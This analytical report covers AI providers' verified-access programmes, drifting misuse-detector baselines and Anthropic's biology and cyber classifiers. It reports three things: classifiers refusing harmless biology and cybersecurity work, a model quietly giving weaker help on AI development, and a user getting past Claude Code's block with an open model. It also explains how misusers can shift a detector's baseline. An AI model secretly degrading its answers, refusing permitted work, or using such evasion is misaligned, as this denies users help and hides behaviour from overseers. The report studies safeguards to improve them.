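Sometimes the answers to all four questions don't show whether a use is legitimate. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it. Anthropic points out that in biology, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that reads only the request cannot reliably distinguish such work from an attempt to cause harm.

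Providers have responded by asking who the user is. The earlier example of 1,000 network scans, 900 by authorised testers and 100 by intruders, shows what they can gain. Suppose the provider verifies 80% of the authorised testers and mistakenly verifies 2% of the intruders:

| | Authorised | Intruders | Share of intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Verified | 720 | 2 | 0.3% |
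| Not verified | 180 | 98 | 35% |

The provider can now loosen its restrictions for the verified group at little risk. But the 180 authorised testers without verification are worse off. Their work hasn't changed since last week, but the share of intruders in their group has risen from one in ten to one in three, so the provider has good reason to treat them more strictly. The fairness of such a programme therefore depends heavily on who can get into it.

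### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made things harder for people acting in good faith. It also argued that powerful models would soon be available from many providers, including as open weights that anyone can download, so defenders should get them early. Members must still follow the usage policies, and may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

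The programme now has at least two levels. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for the first, Daybreak Blue, covers a particular person or service using a particular model and product in a particular workspace or project. Daybreak Red requires separate approval. Neither proof of identity nor membership of Daybreak Blue is enough to get access to the specialist models. The page gives no target time for a decision.

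OpenAI says it is still calibrating its detectors and that they may flag legitimate security work. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, the company may temporarily withdraw access to its cyber models. A business that serves many users can limit the loss of access by sending OpenAI a separate identifier for each one. Without these identifiers, one person's activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access for seven days, unless support restores it sooner.

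Verification also can't guarantee what an agent will do once it is running. An authorised tester's agent might move from the client's network into someone else's. OpenAI tells developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out, to pause ambiguous ones until a person approves them, and to stop the agent if no reviewer is available.

For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other factors. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

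### Anthropic's two programmes

In mid-2026 Anthropic divided the security work it blocked into two categories. The first, which included writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, has almost no legitimate use, and members could not apply to unlock it. The second, which included exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, can help defenders, and verified users could apply for access to it.

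Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
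| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individual applicants need a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a phone for the live selfie Anthropic may ask for. Organisations also supply their registration details and must confirm that they use certain security controls. All applicants describe their work. The higher levels require much more evidence. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access might submit the organisation's security certificate and either professional qualifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

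Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. They may use the programme only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Anthropic warns members that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. In a September letter to a member, Anthropic (2026) repeated that it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the user's status, and offered a form for reporting wrong blocks.

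The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer. In late August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models. It was working with the US government on access to the more capable Mythos class and had enrolled the first participants. The programme now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites researchers to apply through the programme for that model's advanced capabilities. Security approval does not carry over, so a verified penetration tester who asks about virology faces the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

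### Who gets left out

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026) argues forcefully against these programmes from a product engineer's experience. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a simple flaw, but then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to hand over an ID document, wait several business days and accept data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, which demonstrated the flaw, helped to fix it and confirmed that the fix worked.

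Anthropic says everyday secure development, such as reviewing code and patching known issues, doesn't require verification. But the engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits to work against the service. Anthropic counts this kind of check as security work, though many ordinary developers would consider it part of their job.

Some of the complaints are weaker than others. The target wait for Defense Access in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* fell from seven business days in October to two days by early December. The data rule has an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models, though that won't help most individuals. Anthropic says it doesn't share identity verification data for marketing, but it does share it with fraud prevention partners and when the law requires. Someone who objects to giving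 an AI company their passport has no other way to get access.

The engineer also argued that criminals don't ask for approval, because they can use models without safeguards. This was a good point about the flaw in question, since an unrestricted model was enough, but it is less persuasive for attacks that only the most capable restricted models can carry out. A provider gains more from checking who its users are as the gap between those models and the open ones widens.

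Independent researchers can join Defense Access, but only organisations can apply for the higher levels, whatever evidence an individual provides. A freelance bug hunter can therefore get help confirming that a vulnerability is real, but not developing offensive tools, even if a company has authorised the work. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar public credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A new company without such a credential would therefore have to wait, even if its testers were excellent.

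Anthropic's reasons are mostly about what it can check. It says it needs to confirm who an organisation is and what it does, with stricter requirements for greater access. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access to them, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but a year-old registration is stronger evidence of a company's age than of its good intentions. The biologists whose accounts Anthropic blocked in September were working scientists, and checking their professional credentials might not have revealed what they were hiding.

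When legitimate users give up, intruders also become a larger share of the users who remain. If half of the 180 unverified testers in the earlier example switch to an open model, intruders make up 98 of the remaining 188, or 52%. The provider could then conclude from its logs that most unverified people who ask for a network scan are criminals.

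## Keeping the reference set up to date

If a provider rebuilds its baseline after legitimate testers have left, it will treat the skewed mix of use that remains as ordinary. If it never rebuilds the baseline, it will keep flagging agents that run overnight, even though they have become normal since 2024. The provider therefore has to decide how fast the baseline should change and who may change it.

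### How fast a baseline moves

A simple moving baseline blends each day's traffic into a running average. Let b(t) be a use's share of traffic in the baseline on day t, and x(t) its actual share that day:

b(t) = (1 − λ) · b(t − 1) + λ · x(t)

The provider chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.01, today's traffic makes up 1% of the baseline and earlier traffic makes up the rest. A day's influence then halves every 69 days, compared with less than seven days when λ is 0.1.

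Suppose a new kind of agent jumps from nothing to 2% of traffic and stays there. After 30 days, its share in the slow baseline is about 0.5%, and in the fast one 1.9%. How long its users keep getting flagged depends on the threshold and on how popular the agent is. If the detector flags any use whose baseline share is below 0.1%, the flags stop at these times:

| Actual share of the new use | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
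|---|---|---|
| 2% | After 6 days | After 1 day |
| 0.2% | After 69 days | After 7 days |
| 0.05% | Never | Never |

Even the slow baseline adapts to a very popular tool within a week, but a use that settles at 0.05% of traffic stays below the threshold whatever λ is. Speakers of a rare language or members of a small profession therefore need some other remedy.

A fast baseline also follows ordinary weekly swings, such as the weekend rise in personal conversations with Claude. If the baseline share of these conversations is 35% on Friday, one weekend at just under 50% raises it by nearly 3 percentage points when λ is 0.1, but by only about 0.3 points when λ is 0.01.

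More seriously, the formula adapts to misuse in the same way. A scam that reaches 0.2% of traffic stops looking unusual after a week if λ is 0.1. If investigators need a month to understand it, the flags will have stopped about three weeks before they finish. Users can also shift the baseline through the traffic they send. A provider can leave confirmed misuse out of x(t), but only after someone has found it.

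One compromise is to run two baselines, one that adapts slowly and one that adapts quickly. A use that is common in the fast baseline but rare in the slow one has grown recently, so reviewers know to look at it before it becomes common in both.

### Windows and scheduled retraining

A sliding window gives equal weight to every day in a recent period and none to earlier days. With a 90-day window, the agent that jumps to 2% of traffic has a baseline share of 0.67% after 30 days and the full 2% after 90. By August, the window contains nothing from the April tax rush, so next year's rush will look new.

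With scheduled retraining, the provider rebuilds the baseline or classifier at set intervals and freezes it in between. Staff can test a frozen version before it goes live, which is hard to do with a baseline that changes every day. But the baseline can't reflect new uses until the next rebuild, so a use that appears the day after a quarterly rebuild may set off flags for three months.

Retraining more often can make a classifier worse. Suprem and colleagues trained misinformation classifiers on the first three months of a 25-month collection of pandemic tweets. The classifiers became less accurate in later months, and adding 11 older public datasets to the training data made them slightly worse. When the team updated the classifiers every month with labels from the most recent period, they approached random guessing after a few rounds, because the new training overwrote what they had learned.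 Classifiers updated every two months lost less accuracy.

The longer interval probably also provided more examples per update, so the experiment doesn't show that frequency alone caused the problem. Other classifiers had also supplied most of the labels. But the experiment does show that an update can destroy useful knowledge. Keeping older examples in the training data reduces this risk. So does comparing the new model with a frozen copy of the old one, as Mousavipour and colleagues' network-intrusion system did.

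High scores on an old reference set can hide poor performance on other data. In the same study, classifiers trained on one set of pandemic headlines were 97% accurate on unseen headlines from that set, but averaged only 50% accuracy across the ten other datasets.

### Normal patterns that retire and return

Selective updating means learning only from new data that seems normal. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) presents a method of this kind for measurements taken over time. One example is rainfall in Wabush, Canada, where frequent heavy rain is unusual over the whole year but normal in August. A detector that counts only overall frequency would flag it every summer.

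The program AnDri cuts past data into short stretches and groups those that are both similar and close together in time. Each group's average becomes a normal pattern. AnDri also calculates how far a new stretch can differ from a pattern and still match it, and how well recent data as a whole must match for the pattern to count as active. It scores new data by the distance to the nearest active pattern. When a pattern stops appearing, AnDri deactivates it but keeps it in memory, then reactivates it as soon as recent data match it again. A provider could use this method to deactivate its tax-season pattern in May and bring it back the following April.

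When no stored pattern fits, AnDri looks for a new group in the recent data. If the group is large enough and differs from every stored pattern, AnDri adds it as a new normal pattern. Otherwise the data get the highest anomaly score.

Park and colleagues tested AnDri on six datasets, including rainfall, road traffic and server activity, but not AI use. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the four datasets that track a single measurement, AnDri beat all six rival methods that work on live data. It scored between 0.77 and 0.96, while the best rival on each dataset scored between 0.64 and 0.84. On the two datasets with many measurements, it was level with the best rival or slightly behind. Its best F1 scores were only 0.24 to 0.52, so even with an ideal threshold it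 missed many anomalies or raised many false alarms.

AnDri needs several examples of a new pattern before it can recognise a group, so the first few always look anomalous. Waiting briefly before reporting an anomaly removes some of these false alarms. For uses where little harm is likely, a provider could similarly watch a new group for a few days before blocking anyone.

AnDri also requires a new group to reach a minimum size, which by default is 1% of the data. At a weather station with frequent heavy rain, a lower minimum made AnDri accept short abnormal downpours as normal. A high minimum makes it treat short-lived normal patterns as anomalies. With a 1% minimum, a provider with a million conversations would accept no pattern with fewer than 10,000, far more than the fifty Amharic conversations in the earlier example. Like ECSMiner, AnDri has no way to check whether a group is legitimate,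 so a large enough spam campaign would qualify as a new normal pattern.

### Learning only from confident cases

*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents RTTAD, a method for tabular data meant to limit what a detector can learn from misuse. It trains a neural network to reconstruct normal rows after parts of them are hidden, and treats a badly reconstructed row as a likely anomaly.

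When new data arrive, RTTAD selects the rows it most confidently classifies as normal or anomalous. It retrains the network to reconstruct the supposedly normal rows better and the supposed anomalies worse, and does not use the uncertain rows. To tie new learning to known normal examples, it also moves the network's internal representation of each supposedly normal row closer to those of the three most similar known normal rows, and pushes the supposed anomalies away.

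The researchers created artificial shifts in 15 public datasets, most of them medical. They sorted the normal rows of each dataset into clusters, trained RTTAD on part of the largest cluster, and kept the other clusters for the test. They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.84 |
| No updating on new data | 0.78 |
| Updating without keeping earlier normal patterns | 0.66 |
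| Updating without the comparison with known normal rows | 0.64 |

The best of the 15 rival methods scored 0.81. Selective updating therefore helped, but updating without the safeguards was much worse than not updating the detector at all. A provider that automates its updates carelessly could make an outdated detector worse.

Even with the safeguards, RTTAD often selected the wrong examples. Huang and colleagues checked its selections in four datasets over the first four rounds. In one dataset, on fetal heart monitoring, about a quarter of the rows it accepted as normal in the second and fourth rounds were anomalies. In another, on handwritten digits, none of the examples it confidently labelled as anomalies after the first round were anomalies. The error rates rose and fell instead of growing steadily, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the errors do not cause lasting damage. Four rounds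 are too few to establish that for a detector that updates itself for years.

### Refreshing test data without reading conversations

Real conversations are the best examples of current use, but privacy rules may prevent staff from reading them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) describes how Microsoft deals with this in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. The system, ProxyDrift, checks whether Microsoft's test questions still resemble what users ask for, and writes new ones when they don't.

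ProxyDrift describes each session with 21 kinds of label. A language model assigns 17 of them, such as the user's intent, the subject and the formality of the request. It does this inside the protected environment that holds the conversations. Ordinary software measures the other four, including length and language. Only the labels leave that environment, and the system adds them up every day.

To compare real use with a test set, ProxyDrift measures the distance between the two sets of shares for each kind of label. It then randomly shuffles the test set's shares among the possible values 50,000 times to find the distance that chance would produce:

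alignment = 1 − (actual distance ÷ average distance after shuffling)

If the actual distance is 0.2 and the average shuffled distance is 0.5, the alignment score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and ProxyDrift replaces any negative score with 0. The overall score gives more weight to the labels that Microsoft's experts consider important and less to labels that largely repeat each other.

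To write new test questions, ProxyDrift first draws a set of labels. It links related labels in a tree and draws each one based on the label it is linked to, because drawing them separately would produce odd combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone. A language model then writes a request that fits the whole set.

Levit and colleagues compared three test sets for creating Excel files with a week of real use in April 2026:

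| Test set | Alignment with real use |
|---|---|
| Older set, written by hand | 0.284 |
| New set, labels drawn separately | 0.897 |
| New set, labels drawn with links | 0.917 |

High scores for the new sets are unsurprising, because ProxyDrift drew their labels from the same shares it then compared them with. The low score of the hand-written set is more informative. The hand-written set had also made Microsoft's product look better than it was. When the team switched to a test set that matched real use, the average accuracy score given by an AI judge fell from 4.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and the average reliability score fell from 3.85 to 3.44. An outdated reference set could inflate a misuse detector's scores in the same way.

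The evidence that the new requests read like real ones is weaker. A language model asked to tell 100 real requests from 100 artificial ones was right 54% of the time, close to chance, but it labeled almost all of them real, including 84% of the artificial ones. When the model was given a list of typical signs of artificial text, its accuracy rose to 65%.

The team also checked the labels by having a model write requests from them and then labelling those requests. The average mismatch between the original and new labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.282 to 0.158 after the team merged confusing labels and rewrote definitions. Rare labels remained a problem. For example, requests meant to express curiosity or uncertainty were often labelled neutral.

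ProxyDrift would have trouble with many of the new uses that set off alarms. It names nine languages and puts the rest under "Other", so Korean and Amharic share a category. If Korean use doubled, Microsoft would see growth in "Other" without knowing which language caused it. When there are too few records to show how two labels are related, the system falls back on their overall frequencies, so artificial requests from a small group may look too much like everyone else's. None of the 21 kinds of label records how long an agent ran or which tools it used. A provider could add these, but someone has to know about a new use before defining a label for it.

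Microsoft built the system to test quality, and its labels don't separate misuse from legitimate use. A test set that matches real traffic would also contain very little misuse. In the earlier example of 200 misusers among a million accounts, a random sample of 1,000 accounts has about an 82% chance of containing no misusers.

### Tests for every new version

A provider therefore needs a separate set of known misuse examples that every new version of its detectors must still catch. It should keep this set out of the training data, since a classifier could otherwise pass by memorising the answers, and prevent automatic updates from changing it. Then, if a spreading scam has shifted the baseline so far that the detectors no longer flag known examples of it, the detectors will fail the test.

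A small drop in the overall score can hide a serious drop for one kind of misuse. Suppose the set has 500 cases, including 40 fake job offers. The old version catches 450 of the 500, including 36 of the fake job offers. The new version does equally well on the other cases but catches only 20 of the fake job offers. Its overall score falls from 90% to about 87%, which might seem acceptable even though it now misses half of the fake job offers. The provider should set a minimum score for each kind of misuse as well as for the whole set.

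A small set can also make a new version look better than it is by chance. If the version catches all 40 examples of some kind of misuse, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. With 300 examples and no misses, the upper limit is about 1%. These figures assume the stored cases are a fair sample of that kind of misuse, but old cases may not resemble what misusers do now. The provider needs to add new cases as investigators confirm them, and to relabel old ones when the written rules change, as they did for campaign speeches.

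A detector that flags everything would pass any misuse test, so each new version also needs to pass a test on known legitimate uses, especially those that earlier versions wrongly flagged.

Another safeguard is a limit on how much the baseline may change in one update. But even if a use's share may grow by at most 10% a week, it can grow 142-fold in a year. Comparing each version with one from a year earlier, as well as with the previous one, would reveal this growth. The limit also slows the growth of legitimate uses in the baseline. A use that starts at 0.01% of the baseline would need about 24 weeks to reach 0.1%, however popular it had become, unless someone could approve a faster change.

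Before switching to a new version, the provider can run it alongside the old one without acting on its flags. Suppose the old version flags 1,150 accounts and the new one flags 1,000, with 900 accounts in common. Reviewers can focus on the 250 accounts that only the old version flagged and the 100 that only the new one did. If many of the 250 turn out to involve misuse, the update has made the detector worse.

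### Who may change the reference set

Official guidance offers only partial help. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describes the field's methods and terminology as "nascent" and lists drift detection among the challenges. It also treats the frequency of monitoring and the balance between automatic monitoring and human checks as unsettled. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance.

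Banks have more experience with this kind of control because they have long depended on statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance recommends that banks validate a model before first using it, monitor its performance, keep an inventory of models and document changes. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough authority to get the model changed.

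The guidance is not binding, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about such systems. But if a bank uses an ordinary statistical model to look for unusual behaviour by its AI agents, that model would probably fall under the guidance even though the agents would not.

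Neither document therefore gives AI providers a procedure to follow, and Microsoft's account of ProxyDrift doesn't provide one either. Levit and colleagues explain how they revised the labels, but don't describe an approval step, an expiry date or a way to return to an earlier version.

Banking practice could be adapted for an AI provider. Take the 600 accounts whose agents collect the names of companies' staff and write to them. If reviewers decide that these are sales teams with a new tool, the entry in the reference set might look like this invented one:

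| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Use | Agents that find company staff and write them sales messages |
| Evidence | 40 accounts drawn at random, no misuse found |
| Rules applied | Usage policy in force from 12 November 2026 |
| Checks that still apply | Phishing classifier, checks for linked accounts |
| Proposed by | Analyst who investigated the accounts |
| Approved by | Reviewer from another team |
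| Next review | 1 June 2027 |
| Previous version | 41 |

Anyone who sees the problem should be able to propose a change, including support staff who handle complaints and employees who speak the language concerned. The approver should be independent of the proposer, because teams have different incentives. A sales team may want fewer blocked customers, while a security team may be blamed for any misuse it misses. The Federal Reserve warns about such conflicts between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. It adds that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the organisation is structured, so moving the approver to another department would not be enough on its own.

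The more harm a new use could cause, the more evidence a provider should require before treating it as normal. Forty clean accounts may be enough to accept a sales tool, since phishing checks still apply, but they would be far too few for a new kind of virology work. For harmless uses, such as haikus in a new language, a provider could let the baseline adjust automatically within its usual limits.

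Sometimes a change can't wait for a full review, for instance when a popular software update causes thousands of false positives overnight. Under the banking guidance, an urgent need may justify using a model before validation is complete, and the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. A provider could suspend automatic blocking for the affected accounts but keep sending flags on those accounts to reviewers.

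Employers who buy a detector from a security firm may not be able to inspect its reference set. Under the guidance, banks should still test a vendor's model and monitor its results even when the vendor withholds code and data, as vendors often do. An employer could do the same with a small set of its own cases, such as permitted agent tasks that an earlier version of the detector had blocked.

### Quotas, expiry dates and rollback

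Rare groups need reserved places in the reference set. If 50 of every million conversations are in Amharic, a random set of 10,000 will probably contain none. A provider could reserve 300 places for them. Amharic would then make up 3% of the set but only 0.005% of real traffic, so the provider should give each of those conversations a weight of 1/600 when it calculates the overall mix of uses. It should give each one full weight when it tests for false positives in Amharic.

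Microsoft did something similar on a small scale. Besides the test sets that matched real traffic, its team made a set of 450 requests that covered every label value, including the rare ones.

Quotas for occupations are harder to fill, because a provider usually doesn't know what its users do for a living. Verified-access programmes could help, since applicants describe their work, but the provider would need members' permission to use their conversations as examples. It would also need people who know the relevant field to label those conversations, because a reviewer without medical training might easily mistake ordinary toxicology for a poisoning plot.

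Every entry should also have a review date, because a sales tool that was harmless in December may have become popular with scammers by June. An entry should stay in force past that date until someone has reviewed it, since letting it lapse would cause legitimate users to be flagged again. Seasonal uses need more than a year before they are retired, and storing inactive patterns, as AnDri does, is safer than deleting them. Known misuse should stay in the test set even when it disappears from traffic, because someone may try it again.

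The provider should keep each version of the reference set together with the rules and detectors in use at the time. If someone appeals in June against a ban from March, staff can then check whether the ban was a mistake under the March version or the rules have changed since. Privacy limits may require the provider to delete the conversations behind an entry. It could keep the labels and the reason for the decision, or replace the conversations with artificial ones, but staff could no longer check the original judgement.

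Keeping old versions also lets the provider undo a bad update. The provider should decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback, such as a failed misuse test or a sudden rise in successful appeals, and who can order one at night or on a weekend. Restoring version 41 would also restore its false positives, so the provider may block the same sales teams again unless it keeps a separate list of the accounts it has cleared since then.

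## Rewriting the rules that classifiers learn

Adding examples to a reference set can correct how a classifier treats one use at a time. But when a classifier blocks almost a whole field, as Claude Fable 5's did with biology, the provider has to change the written rules that the examples are based on.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's *constitution*. According to its August account of Fable 5's biology safeguards, staff revise a constitution by rewriting the rules, asking experts for comments, making new training data from the rules, retraining the classifier and checking what it now blocks.

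Suppose one rule allows people to ask what their blood test means, and another restricts instructions for growing dangerous pathogens. A classifier can't learn much from these two sentences alone, so the developers need many examples of each kind of request, which a language model can write. Some might be worded as if from a worried patient, others as if from a nurse or a student. Each example is labeled allowed or restricted according to its rule, and training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. The classifier then scores each new request by how closely it resembles the restricted examples, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developers choose.

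A classifier trained this way doesn't use the constitution when classifying requests, so editing a rule has no effect until someone makes new examples and retrains the classifier.

An error at any of these steps can cause a classifier to block a legitimate request. The rule may be too strict, the examples may leave out nurses who ask about pathogens, or the threshold may be too low. Raising the threshold is a poor fix for missing examples, because if nurses' requests score as high as those from people with bad intentions, any threshold that allows the first group will also allow the second.

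Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. Its diagram arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful and places the blocking boundary well inside the benign part. Anthropic says it does this because a wide margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and because people who do get past the classifier will usually reach only material from the margin.

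### The price of a missed misuse

The rule for judging a new group of accounts also explains why a provider might want a wide margin. Under that rule, the provider blocks when the probability of misuse exceeds C ÷ (C + H), where C is the harm from a wrong block and H the harm from a missed misuse. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01%, so the provider should block a type of request even if 9,998 out of 10,000 such requests are harmless.

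Suppose a provider receives a million biology requests, with these invented risks:

| Kind of request | Requests | Chance of misuse | Expected misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health questions | 900,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.09 |
| Coursework and clinical questions | 90,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Professional research | 9,000 | 1 in 500 | 18 |
| Requests with clear warning signs | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

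With a cut-off of 0.01%, the provider blocks the last two groups, which contain 10,000 requests. About 118 of these are misuse, so almost 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier is working as the provider intended.

Now suppose the classifier can't tell coursework from professional research. The two groups together contain 99,000 requests, of which about 19 (0.019%) are misuses. That rate is above the cut-off, so the provider blocks both groups, and total blocks rise to 100,000. If retraining taught the classifier to separate them, blocks would fall by 90% and about one more misuse would get through. The provider could instead keep the old classifier and raise the cut-off to 1%, which would reduce blocks by 99% but let about 19 more misuses through.

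Falling back to a weaker model also changes the cut-off. If the weaker model's answer makes a wrong block half as harmful, the cut-off drops to about 0.005%. A provider that offers fallback therefore has a reason to block more requests than a provider that only refuses.

In practice, nobody can calculate the cut-off precisely. The harm from helping someone build a biological weapon is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and the cut-off changes almost in proportion. A classifier's score is also not a probability. To find out whether a given score corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 requests with that score to expect even one case of misuse.

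### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with a much larger safety margin than in any previous release. Its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries and sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Under 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8, but that average included many people who never asked about science.

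Outside testers saw much higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, the rate was about 35%. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain far more difficult technical material than ordinary traffic, so their results are compatible with the 5% figure, but they are a better guide to what a scientist would have experienced.

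The launch also included a safeguard that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, its safety documentation, disclosed that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker help with advanced AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism from AI researchers, it promised to make the safeguard visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Although the share of traffic was tiny, the secrecy mattered to other users too, because someone who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether a classifier had caused it, and so couldn't report the mistake.

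On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of a reported weakness in its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. By 30 June, when it announced the model's return, Anthropic had trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much.

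According to Anthropic, the behaviour that prompted the change was routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. Blocking it therefore prevented little direct harm. But leaving it unblocked could have kept the model off the market, which suggests that a classifier's miss can provoke a government reaction as well as allow harm from misuse.

After Fable 5 came back in July, some users thought it had become less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmark showed that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

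A small outside test gives the best picture of the biology classifier before its revision. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
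| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the testers chose. The testers also emphasised that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. But with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The evidence is stronger that the classifier blocked basic biology almost indiscriminately, which fits Anthropic's description of a deliberately broad launch.

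Anthropic put the revised biology classifier into its own products on 6 August and announced it the next day. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. After retraining, biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give healthcare workers more help with clinical tasks. Flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. The rules still restricted professional research such as virology.

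Complaints didn't stop at once. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quoted an observer who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It also noted earlier reports that harmless requests had stopped whole sessions partway through a task.

By September, biology was no longer the worst area. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The page gives no rates, but Anthropic was confident enough to charge customers for biology requests that the classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It did not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, and told users to expect high fallback rates for them.

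A comparison published with Fable 5.1 on 1 September measured how those cybersecurity safeguards affected performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is cleaner evidence than user complaints because the underlying model was identical, but it covers only one benchmark.

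Agents are especially exposed to such errors because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless file in 1,000 and the errors were independent, an agent that read 200 harmless files would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag, even if the user had typed nothing unusual.

### What an 85% fall measures

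Anthropic's 85% counts fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks in a test, 990 of them on harmless requests. Two very different new classifiers could both reduce the total to 150:

| | Old classifier | New classifier that still catches all 10 misuses | New classifier that catches only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 990 | 140 | 149 |
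| Misuses blocked | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Wrong blocks fall by about 85% in both cases. The figure is therefore good evidence that harmless requests got through much more often, provided that most of the old fallbacks were harmless, as they almost certainly were. But it doesn't show whether the classifier learned to separate harmless requests from risky ones or simply became more lenient. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, wording that allows for some increase in missed misuse.

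Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than this report does, counting only cases where the classifier flags content outside the area it is meant to restrict. A virologist's work on a vaccine is inside that area, so Anthropic would count blocking it as correct even if the work is legitimate. The 85% could therefore include almost no improvement for professional biologists.

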